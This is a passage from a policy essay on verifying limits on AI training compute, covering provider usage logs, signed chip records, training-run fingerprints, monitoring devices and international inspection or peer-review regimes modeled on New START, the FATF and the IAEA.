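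For usage logs, Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each large customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The auditor could compare the total with billed hours and power consumption. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal depends on providers sharing information to catch customers who split their work among them. A 90-day training run could also begin and end between two reports.

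Signed records rely on security features in recent chips. An Nvidia chip in "confidential computing" mode can produce a signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings. A provider could combine this with signed records of the programs it started. A signature shows that nobody altered a record, but it does not stop an operator from leaving a second set of chips out of the records.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of its training run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with the transcript, and rerun short stretches of training to see whether the results matched. This could show how large a declared run was, and a single sampled chip could reveal a run the developer had hidden.

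*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing much of this with separate devices that owners could add to existing chips. A network tap would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Power meters would give an independent estimate of how much computing the data center had done. If the declared jobs accounted for only 60% of that estimate, the operator would have to explain the rest.

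These devices could distinguish training from serving a chatbot, which would help enforce a limit on large training runs. But they would not show whether the person giving instructions worked for the Singapore subsidiary or its Chinese parent. Finding that out still depends on the identity checks described earlier and on people willing to report what they know, which is why Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers among their layers of verification.

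### Could states check together?

Governments that broadly trust each other could start by recognizing each other's licensed cloud providers. For example, Malaysia would license operators that identified large tenants and kept usage logs, and the United States would accept that license in place of its own checks. Singapore's request for "trusted access" suggests a similar arrangement. The United States would have to believe that Malaysia would withdraw a license from a profitable operator, and Malaysia would want a promise that the United States would not change the rules a month later. Neither has much reason to be confident of this after the events of November 2026, but accredited auditors from outside both governments could help.

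Recognition would be little use between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's regulator of protecting its own companies. Joint inspection requires less trust because each side sends its own people. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspecting data centers would be manageable too. A team that finished one site a week could visit about 50 a year, so 16 teams could visit all 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues found outside the United States in a year.

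Getting a state to consent to inspections is the harder part, because inspectors near a cluster might steal model weights or learn trade secrets. This fear has a precedent. In 1999 US officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover in the UN's inspection teams in Iraq. Monitoring devices could replace some visits if both sides trusted them. Engineers from each state could examine the design, take apart some units picked at random from a finished batch, and install the others. That would make it harder to hide a back door, though neither side could completely rule one out.

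The same distrust affects location checks. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's cyber regulator called in Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip. A network of landmarks run only by Nvidia would confirm Beijing's fears. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could prove a chip was in "an allowable area" without revealing where. States would still have to agree on who designs that hardware and who runs the landmarks.

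A body like the Financial Action Task Force would inspect governments instead of data centers. Experts from member states would review whether Malaysia had a law on identifying large tenants and whether anyone enforced it. If either fell short, the body would put Malaysia on a public list, and chip suppliers and banks would treat business there as riskier. In 2023, Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a similar organization that would certify each jurisdiction's oversight of civilian AI. Members would bar imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

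Peer review is the easiest design for a host state to accept because it needs no foreign inspectors in data centers. But members must be willing to criticize friendly governments and accept criticism themselves. If the United States wrote the standards alone, they would look like another American export rule. Peer review would also work better against careless hosts than hostile ones, because a government can pass an excellent law while its intelligence service trains a model in secret.

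An AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the machines as well as the laws. States would declare their large clusters, and international inspectors would verify the declarations with visits, seals, cameras and usage records. Relying on declared sites is dangerous. IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s, and the agency later began to weigh a wider range of information about each state. An AI agency would face the same problem with chips bought before any registry existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests finding those chips through self-reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers, but says this is less reliable than equipping new chips for verification at the factory.

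Chips are also harder to safeguard than uranium in that their use can change quickly. Inspectors can seal a container of uranium and find it unchanged six months later, but a cluster can switch from weather forecasting to training a dangerous model in an afternoon. The agency would need continuous records of use, which are more intrusive than a seal and reveal more about the customer.

An AI agency would also need different political terms from the IAEA's. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the United States, China or the other three recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out most of the world's computing power. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. To be useful between the two, an AI agency would therefore need access to data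 centers in both countries, as well as in places like Malaysia, and a penalty that neither could block alone.
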